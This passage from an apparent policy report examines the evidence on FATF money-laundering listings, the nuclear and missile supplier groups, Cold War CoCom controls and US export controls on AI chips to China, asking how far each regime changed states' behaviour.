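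The researchers also asked industry specialists how banks choose their customers. Large banks check names against dozens or even hundreds of lists, which often conflict, and buy detailed information about individual customers from specialist firms. A list of countries is crude by comparison. An association of thirteen global banks has a standard questionnaire for judging the risks of doing business with another bank, and none of its 107 questions refers to the FATF's lists. But the researchers conducted only a handful of interviews, mostly about institutions in rich countries, and a bank that uses many lists may still react to the FATF's.

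The most recent evidence suggests the opposite. Lagarda and Verastegui of the Inter-American Development Bank assembled quarterly data on the money moving in and out of 86 countries, 45 of which had spent time on the grey list. The data included payments between banks, investment and loans, and currency trading.

The researchers used two methods. In the first, machine-learning programs searched a long list of economic conditions for those that best predict listings and financial flows. The researchers then estimated how far flows in the quarters around a listing departed from the levels those conditions predict. In the second, they looked for a sudden break in flows in the quarter when the FATF published its decision. A country cannot choose that quarter, so a break then is less likely to have another cause.

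Both methods show a drop in inflows. Using one version of the first method, Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that bank inflows fell by 1.8 percent of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 2.3 percent. The breaks at publication were smaller, about 1.25 and 1.4 percent. As a check, they randomly moved the listing dates to other FATF meetings 500 times, and the resulting breaks clustered around zero. Results for outflows were less consistent. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflow came back, perhaps because banks close accounts faster than they reopen them.

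The estimated fall in bank inflows calls for caution because it is distinguishable from zero only when the model includes further controls, such as American interest rates. Without them, the model accounts only for lasting differences between countries and for events common to all countries in a given quarter. But American interest rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, so the model should already have accounted for them. Some of the change may instead come from countries with incomplete data dropping out, which was the problem with Morse's sample. Lagarda and Verastegui repeated the analysis on a common set of countries and years and got similar but noisier results. The break at the publication date is probably their better evidence.

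*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) examines FATF evaluations, whether or not a listing follows. It relies on the FATF setting the order of evaluations years ahead, so that a country's turn has little to do with the state of its economy. The study matched each evaluated country with five similar ones that were not under evaluation at the time, and followed them from two years before the report to four years after it.

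Trade fell by 3.7 percent relative to the comparison countries, while foreign direct investment, such as building a factory or buying a company abroad, rose by 8.1 percent. The researchers suggest that stricter checks add a cost to each of a trader's many payments, while a foreign investor may go through them only once and then benefit for years from a more trustworthy financial system. Trade also held up better with partners whose controls were already stricter, because the evaluation brought the two countries' rules closer.

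### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Morse and her critics looked at the total that banks owe across borders at a given moment, whereas Lagarda and Verastegui looked at flows during a quarter. Suppose a country's cross-border bank debt equals 20 percent of its annual GDP, and inflows fall for one quarter by 1.3 percent of that quarter's GDP. The loss is about 0.3 percent of annual GDP, or less than 2 percent of the debt. Anyone studying the debt could easily miss it unless the fall lasted many quarters. A payment from a customer abroad may also leave no lasting debt between banks.

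A bank that expects a listing can start to withdraw when the evaluators finish their visit, months before the FATF names the country. A simple comparison of the periods before and after the listing would miss that part of the loss. Losses also differ between countries, which an overall average doesn't show. Lagarda and Verastegui put the fall in bank inflows at 2.1 percent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies, against 0.9 percent in advanced ones.

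The rise in foreign investment that Fracassi and colleagues found is compatible with this, because most evaluated countries never go on a list. Investors may welcome reform in the average country while banks withdraw from the worst performers.

Overall, the evidence suggests that a listing costs countries money, mainly those that depend heavily on foreign banks, but probably less than Morse's 16 percent. Governments may well fear a larger loss than they would suffer. Case-Ruchala and Nance think that this fear accounts for most of the list's effect, and that officials, bankers and scholars sustain it by repeating it. In the earlier model of when a government gains by joining, governments also act on the loss they expect, so an exaggerated threat can succeed as long as nobody tests it. Relying on this fear takes little effort from the club, but the threat could stop working if a few governments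 ignored the list without visible harm.

Incomplete recovery after delisting may also be a problem. Governments reform because they expect banks to return, but the FATF cannot order banks to do so. Morse pointed out that the FATF has urged banks to judge risks case by case instead of leaving whole countries, with limited success. If governments expected half the damage to outlast the listing, listed governments would have less reason to comply, although unlisted ones would have more reason to stay off the list.

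### More laws, but less crime?

The FATF aims to reduce money laundering and the crimes that produce the money. Fracassi and colleagues found that detected money-laundering cases rose by 31 percent after an evaluation, but they found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the following four years. This doesn't prove that the rules fail, because crime statistics are poor, four years may be too short, and better policing can raise the number of recorded crimes while the true number falls. Criminals may also move their money to a country with weaker controls.

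Morse reported that countries with comprehensive laws against financing terrorism later had fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks, but she warned against reading this as cause and effect. A government worried enough about terrorism to pass such a law is probably taking many other measures against it.

Repeated listings also cast doubt on what the laws achieve. Lagarda and Verastegui record that the FATF put Panama on a list in 2000, 2014 and 2019, and the Philippines in 2000, 2010 and 2021. Both countries had satisfied the FATF between listings. The standards also became stricter over this period, so a second or third listing does not necessarily mean that earlier reforms were a sham. Still, passing the required laws was evidently not enough to keep a country off the lists. Proposals to certify jurisdictions for AI could run into the same problem.

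Blacklisting also hurts honest customers. The financial data do not separate legal money from illegal money, but the flows shrink in channels that ordinary trade and investment use. For a time, no foreign bank would deal with Vanuatu or Nauru. Some of the lost payments may have moved to cryptocurrencies or informal money-transfer networks, which are harder for the authorities to trace. If so, the fall in recorded flows overstates the economic damage.

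### Iran, North Korea and Russia

A listing is a weak threat to a country that has already lost access to foreign banks. North Korea was under heavy sanctions before the FATF called for countermeasures against it. Much of its foreign income now comes from sources that do not depend on banks being willing to deal with it, such as arms sales and stolen cryptocurrency, so the risk rating banks give it matters little.

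Iran briefly stood to gain from complying with the FATF. In 2016, after the nuclear deal had lifted many sanctions, its government promised the FATF a programme of reforms, and the FATF suspended its countermeasures. In 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions, which gave foreign banks a reason to avoid Iran whatever it did about money laundering. Opponents of reform in Tehran argued that openness would expose the channels the country used to evade sanctions. The FATF reimposed full countermeasures in February 2020, when Iran had still not ratified two of the treaties it required. Iran finished approving both in 2025, but with reservations that the FATF considered too broad, and it stayed on the black list.

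Russia's case is different because the FATF could not agree to blacklist it after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia was one of the first countries on the list, in June 2000. It passed new laws, came off the list in October 2002 and became a FATF member the following year, one of the most complete successes the system has had. In February 2023, a year after the invasion, the FATF suspended Russia's membership. Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to blacklist Russia as well, but the record of listings up to February 2025 has no Russian entry after 2002. Russia also kept its place in the Eurasian regional body, which it had helped to found.

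The FATF decides by consensus, and its members include China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Saudi Arabia, all of which kept doing business with Russia. Bloomberg reported in May 2023 that Russia had warned India of damage to defence and energy projects if India did not help keep Russia off the lists. The FATF's last evaluation of Russia, in 2019, was also a technical obstacle because it had been fairly favourable. Banks trust the lists partly because the lists appear to rest on such evaluations, and listing Russia over the war would have made the lists look like another form of sanctions. Ukraine could answer that Russia's dealings with Iran and North Korea were a financial risk in their own right.

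Western banks had largely left Russia already, so a listing would have mattered most to the banks Russia could still use, in countries such as India, Turkey and China. By admitting large countries from outside the West, the FATF had extended its rules to most of the world's banking, but it had also given the governments of Russia's remaining banking partners a say in whom it could list.

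## Nuclear and missile supplier groups

Members of a supplier group have to turn away business themselves, whereas the FATF's members leave it mostly to banks to shun the countries they name. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) first met in 1975, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) dates from 1987. Each keeps a list of sensitive goods and sets the terms, if any, on which members should export them.

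### Inspections as the price of nuclear goods

In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, notes that the reactor had no safeguards, partly because Canada agreed to the sale before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed. Safeguards are the inspections and record checks the agency uses to look for civilian material being diverted to weapons.

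The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five states with nuclear weapons and obliges its other parties to forgo them. Neither India nor France, a major exporter, had signed it. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, therefore wanted an understanding among suppliers that did not depend on the treaty. He chose a small, quiet conference over a large public one, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Seven countries founded the group: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

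French officials feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves. But Japan and West Germany were unlikely to take part without France, so Kissinger promised that the group would act only by consensus. That brought France in and gave it a veto.

The founders quickly agreed on a trigger list of nuclear goods, such as reactors and uranium enrichment equipment. When a state without nuclear weapons orders a listed item, the order triggers a demand for safeguards. The buyer's government must promise not to use the item for an explosion. It must also protect the item from theft and let the IAEA inspect it. It needs the supplier's consent to pass on the most sensitive items. Each exporting government then makes its own licensing decision.

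At first the safeguards covered only what the buyer had imported, so a country could run an inspected foreign reactor while also running its own uninspected weapons plant. Full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear activities, would have closed that gap. By September 1975, British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers wanted to demand them and that two more would agree if France did. France refused. The group stopped meeting in 1977, partly because France feared that developing countries would see another meeting as suppliers uniting against them, and partly because the new Carter administration had turned to other forums.

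The Nuclear Suppliers Group met again in March 1991, just after the Gulf War, amid alarm about Iraq's secret weapons programme. The Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* recounts how inspections over the following months revealed how much equipment Iraq had bought from Western firms. In 1992 the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. They also added a list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. France had by then decided to join the NPT, so every member was or soon would be a party. Stewart points out that the members could therefore adopt the rule without disturbing trade among themselves. The rule instead restricted exports to outsiders such as India and Pakistan.

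The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) now has 48 members, and its guidelines are not legally binding. Its members have refused listed goods to few NPT parties, according to the NSG's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), and almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected programmes. Most countries can therefore buy listed goods if they accept inspection. Some proposals for AI chips borrow this design.

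### A stricter rule for missiles

Buyers have much less chance of approval under the MTCR, which the G7 countries founded. Its strictest controls cover rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Under its guidelines, members should almost always refuse to export these, whatever the buyer's purpose, and must never export factories for making them. Space rockets fall under the same rule because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead. Members decide case by case on less sensitive parts.

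Under a no-undercut rule, a member must consult any member that has refused to sell a listed item before making a similar sale. Otherwise, the buyer could take its order to another member. The regime has no inspectors, however, and membership does not entitle a state to buy from other members.

An outsider that behaves well may therefore still not get the technology, which makes the MTCR closer to pure supply denial. *Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of delivery* (2022) describes a perception, present from the start, that the MTCR serves the haves against the have-nots. In 2002 governments launched the Hague Code of Conduct, a lighter set of commitments to restraint and openness about missile programmes that does not control trade. More than 140 states have joined, but China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have not.

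### Argentina, Brazil and South Africa

Three outsiders with advanced programmes joined the MTCR, Argentina in 1993 and Brazil and South Africa in 1995. Each had wanted things that the supplier countries controlled, but each had also gone through political change at home.

Argentina had been developing the Condor II ballistic missile with Egypt and Iraq. The United States pressed Argentina hard to cancel it, and supplier controls made parts harder to get. President Carlos Menem cancelled the project in 1991. He also wanted American help with a struggling economy and firmer control over the air force, which ran the project.

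Argentina and Brazil had returned to civilian rule in the 1980s and were winding down their nuclear rivalry. In December 1991 they signed an agreement with the IAEA that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, an arrangement known as full-scope safeguards. The NSG made such safeguards a condition of supply four months later, so its rule can't explain their decision. But the United States had demanded full-scope safeguards since 1978, so individual suppliers may have had some influence. Brazil also wanted technology for its space rocket, which export controls had delayed, and it was able to join the MTCR without giving up the rocket.

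South Africa built six nuclear bombs despite years of embargoes. When the United States cut off its reactor fuel in the 1970s, South Africa already had an enrichment programme, and it later made both fuel and weapons material. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled around 1990, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and both the Cold War and white rule were ending. South Africa later scrapped its space rocket under American pressure. Pressure seems to explain that decision better than it explains giving up the bombs, which had largely lost their purpose.

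### China's missile pledges

China was a harder case because it was a supplier itself. The Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* says the MTCR's founders regarded China as one of the regime's targets. China sold medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988 and was helping Pakistan's missile programme.

The United States imposed sanctions on China in 1991 for missile transfers to Pakistan, and lifted them the next year after China promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines. The United States imposed sanctions again in 1993, and China made another promise in 1994 to get them lifted. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) cites a CIA report that Chinese help to Pakistan's missile programme increased in the first half of 1999.

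In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It used the MTCR's limits, which cover missiles able to carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. It also promised to publish a list of goods that would need an export licence. Within an hour, the United States waived sanctions, but only for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran, and said it would again process applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets. China published the list in August 2002.

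The United States had granted China relief three times for much the same restraint. Such bargains can reward a government for holding back some concessions to trade later. American officials countered that each promise was more specific than the last, and so easier to hold China to.

China wanted more than relief from sanctions. In 2000 Congress had just approved permanent normal trade relations, and one American official thought Beijing was partly acknowledging the administration's work on that bill. Beijing also had reason to prevent the automatic sanctions on Chinese weapons exporters that a Republican senator was pushing for.

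For *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, Medeiros (2002) studied two decades of these negotiations and spent much of 2000 in China. Medeiros concludes that American rewards and penalties mattered throughout, but more for nuclear exports than for missile exports. By the early 2000s China's nuclear exports were few and under safeguards, while its missile exports had narrowed but still substantially helped Pakistan and Iran. How far China moved depended on whether its officials accepted the principle behind a rule, whether its bureaucracy could implement the rule, and what other foreign policy goals it had. Beijing also tied some pledges to its wider relationship with Washington, so American plans for missile defence made it less cooperative.

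China joined the NSG in May 2004, but the MTCR turned it down that year, as the Arms Control Association (2004) reported. Membership did not end China's nuclear trade with Pakistan. China later agreed to build two more reactors there, although Pakistan did not have full-scope safeguards, and argued that an agreement made before it joined the NSG covered them. Most other members disagreed, but the NSG had no way to stop the sale.

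### Buyers and sellers outside the clubs

Pakistan had taken advantage of the years when the NSG did not meet to advance its own programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked for a contractor to URENCO, a European enrichment company, and passed URENCO's centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in weapons. France cancelled the sale of a plant for extracting plutonium, but by then Khan was buying parts for centrifuges, which gave Pakistan another way to make a bomb.

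Khan's buyers mostly ordered goods that were not on the trigger list. One example was inverters, which adjust the frequency of an electric current and are also used in factories and lifts. Stewart found that British officials knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters for enrichment. They hesitated to restrict a common industrial product, and by the time they sought help from other suppliers, the NSG was no longer meeting. In the autumn of 1978, the same year Khan had working centrifuges, Britain decided to control inverters itself and began approaching other countries one by one.

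From the late 1980s the network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya also received a weapon design. The network had parts made in Malaysia, which was not an NSG member, and shipped them through Dubai. But it also used firms and workshops in member states such as Switzerland and Turkey, so membership alone did not keep a country's exports under control. In 2003 American and European authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

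In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The council can bind states outside the supplier groups, which the groups themselves cannot do, because UN members have agreed in advance to carry out its decisions. But any of the council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so the council cannot use this power against them.

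North Korea spread missile technology much as Khan spread centrifuge technology. It obtained Soviet Scud missiles from Egypt, copied them and sold its versions to Iran, Syria, Pakistan and others. The MTCR's members could not pressure North Korea by threatening to cut off sales, because it already bought almost nothing from them. In talks in 2000 North Korea asked for $1 billion a year to stop exporting missiles, and the United States refused. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying Scuds to Yemen under sacks of cement, but the United States let it go because no law forbade the sale. The Security Council banned North Korean missile exports in 2006.

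Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, examined Russia, China and North Korea as suppliers and found that the usual controls sometimes slowed their trade or made it more expensive, but left it largely unaffected. The trade is also hard to cut off when one outsider pays another in technology. Pakistan, for example, based a missile on a North Korean design, and many analysts believe it paid partly with centrifuge technology.

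Outside suppliers can also weaken members' commitment to the rules. China, still outside the MTCR, sold armed drones to countries that the United States had turned away. In 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules on large drones, partly because of China's sales, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In January 2025 the United States also made some missiles, drones and space rockets easier to export to trusted partners.

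### Did the controls slow anyone down?

Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so statistical evidence is thin. In 2012 the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven countries that had started dedicated weapons programmes before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and they took about seventeen years.

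The timing fits the view that supplier controls slow programmes down, since exporters began to coordinate in the early 1970s. Hymans preferred the explanation that many of the later programmes belonged to governments that managed their scientists badly. The most capable states had also mostly started earlier. The count can't separate these causes.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that countries that had received sensitive nuclear help from other states, such as enrichment plants or weapon designs, were more likely to acquire the bomb than countries that had not. Countries determined to build a bomb may also seek more help, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of the help, but it gives some reason to think that cutting off supply matters. The suppliers in this comparison were governments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2010) notes have the resources and expertise to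 undermine export controls.

The physicist R. Scott Kemp is more doubtful. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he thinks policymakers are wrong to assume that most countries' ability to make nuclear weapons depends on what they can buy abroad. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, by contrast, stresses that imports meant for peaceful use played a prominent part in the known cases of proliferation. Both may be right, since a government in a hurry will import what it can, even if it could have succeeded without the imports. The controls probably delayed weapons programs, especially in countries with little industry of their own, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

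### The exception for India

India had prompted the suppliers to organise, and their refusals hurt it. By 2008 its reactors were running at around half capacity for lack of uranium. Yet it had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and had no intention of giving them up. The NPT reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that tested before 1967, so India could join only by disarming, and full-scope safeguards would have opened its weapons plants to inspectors. In terms of the earlier model of when a state benefits from joining, India would have lost more by complying than through any trade restrictions the suppliers could impose.

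The United States set out to change the rule instead. It wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, and saw a large market there for reactors. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the plan in July 2005. The NSG had to approve it by consensus, and several small countries objected. According to the Pacific Forum (2019), Austria and Ireland held out longest, reportedly with Chinese encouragement. They wanted trade to end automatically if India tested another weapon. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had opposed the deal. The NSG approved the plan on 6 September 2008.

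The Nuclear Suppliers Group's decision lets members sell listed goods to India for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards, even though its other facilities remain closed. It notes that India had undertaken to:

- separate its civilian plants from its military ones
- accept wider inspection powers at the civilian plants
- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lack it
- follow the NSG's own export guidelines
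- continue its moratorium on tests

The decision does not require trade to stop if India breaks one of these commitments. But the Carnegie Endowment (2008) points out that the decision is based on them, and members can call a meeting if they think circumstances have changed.

Supporters argued that the old rule had kept India out of the system for thirty years without disarming it. The waiver put more of India's reactors under inspection and tied its exports to the group's guidelines. India has not tested a nuclear weapon since, and it has joined the MTCR. But some of this might have happened anyway. India had declared its testing moratorium in 1998, and it passed a stricter export law in June 2005, a month before the deal with Bush.

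The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Critics feared that imported fuel for civilian reactors would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs. They also thought the waiver unfair to countries that had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for access that India now got while keeping its weapons. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, and China's reactor sales to Pakistan became harder to condemn. The rule was not fully holding even before the waiver. Stewart notes that members were complaining in 1994 about Russia's plans to supply India with a nuclear power plant and enriched uranium. The waiver made such exceptions a policy for India, which the largest members wanted closer ties with.

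The suppliers' commercial reward has been modest. India's 2010 liability law, which exposed equipment makers to claims after an accident, discouraged American and French companies. Japan signed a nuclear agreement with India in 2016, but *Little Progress Seen in Japan's Nuclear Plant Exports to India* (2026) reported that reactor sales had hardly advanced. India has had more success obtaining fuel, and in July 2026 it secured a new deal for Australian uranium (Mukherji, *Can Australian uranium fuel India's nuclear future without sparking arms race?*, 2026).

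India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and its application is still pending, according to the EurAsian Times (2026). China, which has a veto, objects that India is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Missile Technology Control Regime, where China has no vote, admitted India in 2016.

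## Technology denial from CoCom to the chip controls on China

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc because the bloc was an adversary. The nuclear suppliers will sell to most buyers that accept inspection, but for most of its life CoCom didn't offer its targets that option. Since 2022 the United States has followed a similar policy towards China, withholding the chips that train and run AI models. Both policies are close to pure supply denial, and people disagree about whether each held the adversary back or pushed it to build its own supply.

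### How CoCom decided

CoCom had no treaty and no power to enforce its decisions. The Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubts that the members ever wrote their agreement down. Secrecy kept some European governments in CoCom, since open debate at home might have forced them to leave. CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953, including West Germany and Japan.

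CoCom's members kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered goods with both civilian and military uses, such as jet engines and computers. A government whose firm wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask for an exception, which officials meeting weekly in Paris had to approve unanimously. They approved most requests. In 1977 they rejected only 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. The members disagreed more than these figures suggest, because governments often settled awkward sales privately or never submitted them.

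At first Washington used aid to hold CoCom together. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, over three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. Washington also threatened, by law, to end aid to any country that sold embargoed goods, but it never did so. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than American aid. The embargo list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, partly because European members wanted to sell more.

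The allies still found CoCom useful in the 1970s, but they resented how the United States behaved in it. American officials routinely missed deadlines for deciding on other members' requests. Foreign firms also needed American permission to resell American goods, and some suspected that the delays were meant to help their American competitors. In July 1978 President Jimmy Carter blocked the sale of a Sperry-Univac computer to the Soviet Union. A French firm eventually won the contract, and in April 1979 Carter reversed the policy.

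### Toshiba and Kongsberg

A firm could also defeat the controls by lying to its own government. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, sold the Soviet Union four milling machines in 1981 for $17.4 million. The machines could shape ship propellers 30 feet across, and smoother propellers make submarines harder to hear. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls.

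CoCom's rules barred the export of machine tools that cut along three or more axes. The machines Toshiba Machine was selling had nine, so it told Japanese officials it was exporting a two-axis model, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for that model. Toshiba Machine sold four more machines in 1983 and passed them off as drilling equipment.

After the sales became public in 1987, Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Until then, according to the US National Academies, Japanese officials had largely trusted firms to fill in their licence applications truthfully.

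Estimates of the damage to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion. In *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the American diplomat Merton traces one estimate, $30 billion, mainly to an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines. The Soviet navy also had spies, and the National Academies concluded that many of the worst losses of the period came through espionage, which export controls do little to stop.

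### Copying IBM

Soviet engineers began close to the frontier of computing. In 1951 they finished the first computer in continental Europe that stored its own program (Goodman 1979, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*). They then fell behind, most visibly in the number of computers they built. The Soviet Union made perhaps 3,000 M-20 and M-220 machines over about fifteen years, while IBM built more than 14,000 computers of a single series between 1960 and 1963.

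By the 1960s Soviet planners wanted a family of compatible computers, so that a program written for a small machine would also run on a large one. Their own attempt, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program, and factories probably made no more than a thousand of the machines. In 1969 the Soviet Union and its East European allies decided to base a joint family, called Ryad, on the design of the IBM 360. IBM had already proved the design, and the planners hoped to use the enormous stock of software written for it.

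The Soviet bloc only partly succeeded in copying IBM's computers. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) reports that an East German model ran IBM's operating system unmodified, but Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on a Soviet one. Another CIA report, *Soviet Ryad Computer Program*, found the project at least three years behind schedule. The 1980 report put the bloc's general-purpose computers about seven years behind the West's in the mid-1970s. It projected that the bloc would be using the equivalent of early-1970s Western machines in the late 1980s, a lag of about fifteen years.

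### Why the Soviet bloc fell behind

The best evidence that the embargo mattered is an earlier CIA report that Moscow badly needed equipment for mass-producing integrated circuits, and that CoCom and American controls had so far kept that equipment out. Designs were much harder to withhold. The developers of Ryad learned more from IBM's technical documents, some of them openly available, than from the IBM machines they obtained. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes".

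Merton finds little hard evidence for that view. In 1986 the CIA estimated that Soviet chipmaking was eight to nine years behind America's. It called export controls only "possibly" a factor and blamed poor Soviet production and management more. The Soviet Union often wasted the Western technology it acquired. Years after Xerox sold it 4,000 photocopiers, many sat unused, and 85 percent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand. But Moscow lobbied hard against the controls, which suggests that they hurt.

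Goodman blames much of the Soviet lag in computing on self-isolation. Moscow limited its own specialists' travel and took less Western technology than it could have. East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia had more contact with Western specialists, and their smaller computer industries were in some ways more sophisticated than the Soviet one. CoCom restricted them too, so the embargo can't easily explain why they did better.

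The embargo doesn't fully explain why Soviet computing became separate and inferior. Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that controls and Soviet policy together widened the gap, but that the decisive turn came when the controls loosened. In 1967, within months of the United States allowing licences for simple computer production lines in Eastern Europe, the Soviet leadership shifted resources from its own designs to foreign ones, which tied Soviet computing to a competitor that kept advancing.

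The embargo probably added some years to the Soviet lag in chipmaking, but the Soviet system itself caused most of the lag. The Soviet case is a poor guide to China, because Chinese firms are very good at absorbing foreign technology and turning it into products.

### The chip rules of October 2022

CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and works by consensus, so the United States could not use it against China and acted alone in October 2022. The new US rules put advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, on the American control list. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, exporters also needed licences for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers or chip factories.

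The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The United States controls the export of these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The rule extends licence requirements to foreign-made advanced chips bound for certain countries (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). Almost every advanced chip factory depends on American tools or software, so a Taiwanese factory has to follow the rule even though Taiwan never agreed to it.

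Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just within the limits. The 2022 rules restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with each other, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chip to China as the H800. A year later the United States replaced that test with one based on total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The strictest controls now cover chips that score at least 4,800, and chips that score at least 1,600 if their score divided by their area in square millimetres is at least 5.92.

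Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368. Its area is roughly 814 square millimetres, so it scores 2.9 points per square millimetre. The chip therefore passed both tests, and its total score was just below 2,400, where a second tier of controls began.

Washington then needed Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms make much of the machinery in chip factories. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The Dutch government had kept those machines from China since 2019 under American pressure. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its controls in July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted some of ASML's older machines that September. In the meantime Chinese factories stocked up, and China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the third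 quarter of 2023.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule for the whole world. People called it the diffusion rule because it governed the spread of AI technology. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries faced caps, which companies could exceed by meeting security standards.
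- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed shut out.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule offered access to destinations that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". Access for the middle tier was therefore conditional. The conditions mostly concerned guarding data centres and keeping chips and models from being diverted, and they did not limit how a country built its own AI.

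Exporters were to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. It did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips meanwhile went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

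### Sales to China, then tighter rules

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August it arranged to take 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from those sales. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that officials would now decide on such licences case by case, rather than presuming they would refuse them. At the same time, the United States raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range.

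The conditions protected American buyers and guarded against misuse by the Chinese military. The rule, published in the Federal Register, let a seller ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it shipped to customers for use in the United States. The buyer in China had to screen its customers so that barred organisations could not use the chips remotely.

On 16 November 2026, three days before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the administration tightened the controls again. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need an American licence, because the chips could end up in China. American companies running data centres there are exempt. The rule also closes a large gap by giving overseas data centres 90 days to get a licence if they supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Those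 that don't get one risk losing access to American chips.

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). Trump's summit with Xi was friendly, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved. Trump had restricted technology, or threatened to, before earlier high-level meetings with China. A foreign government may reasonably conclude that the controls are partly a bargaining tool.

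### Rare earths

China also had leverage, because it refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and makes most of these magnets. Carmakers, weapons manufacturers and makers of chip equipment need them.

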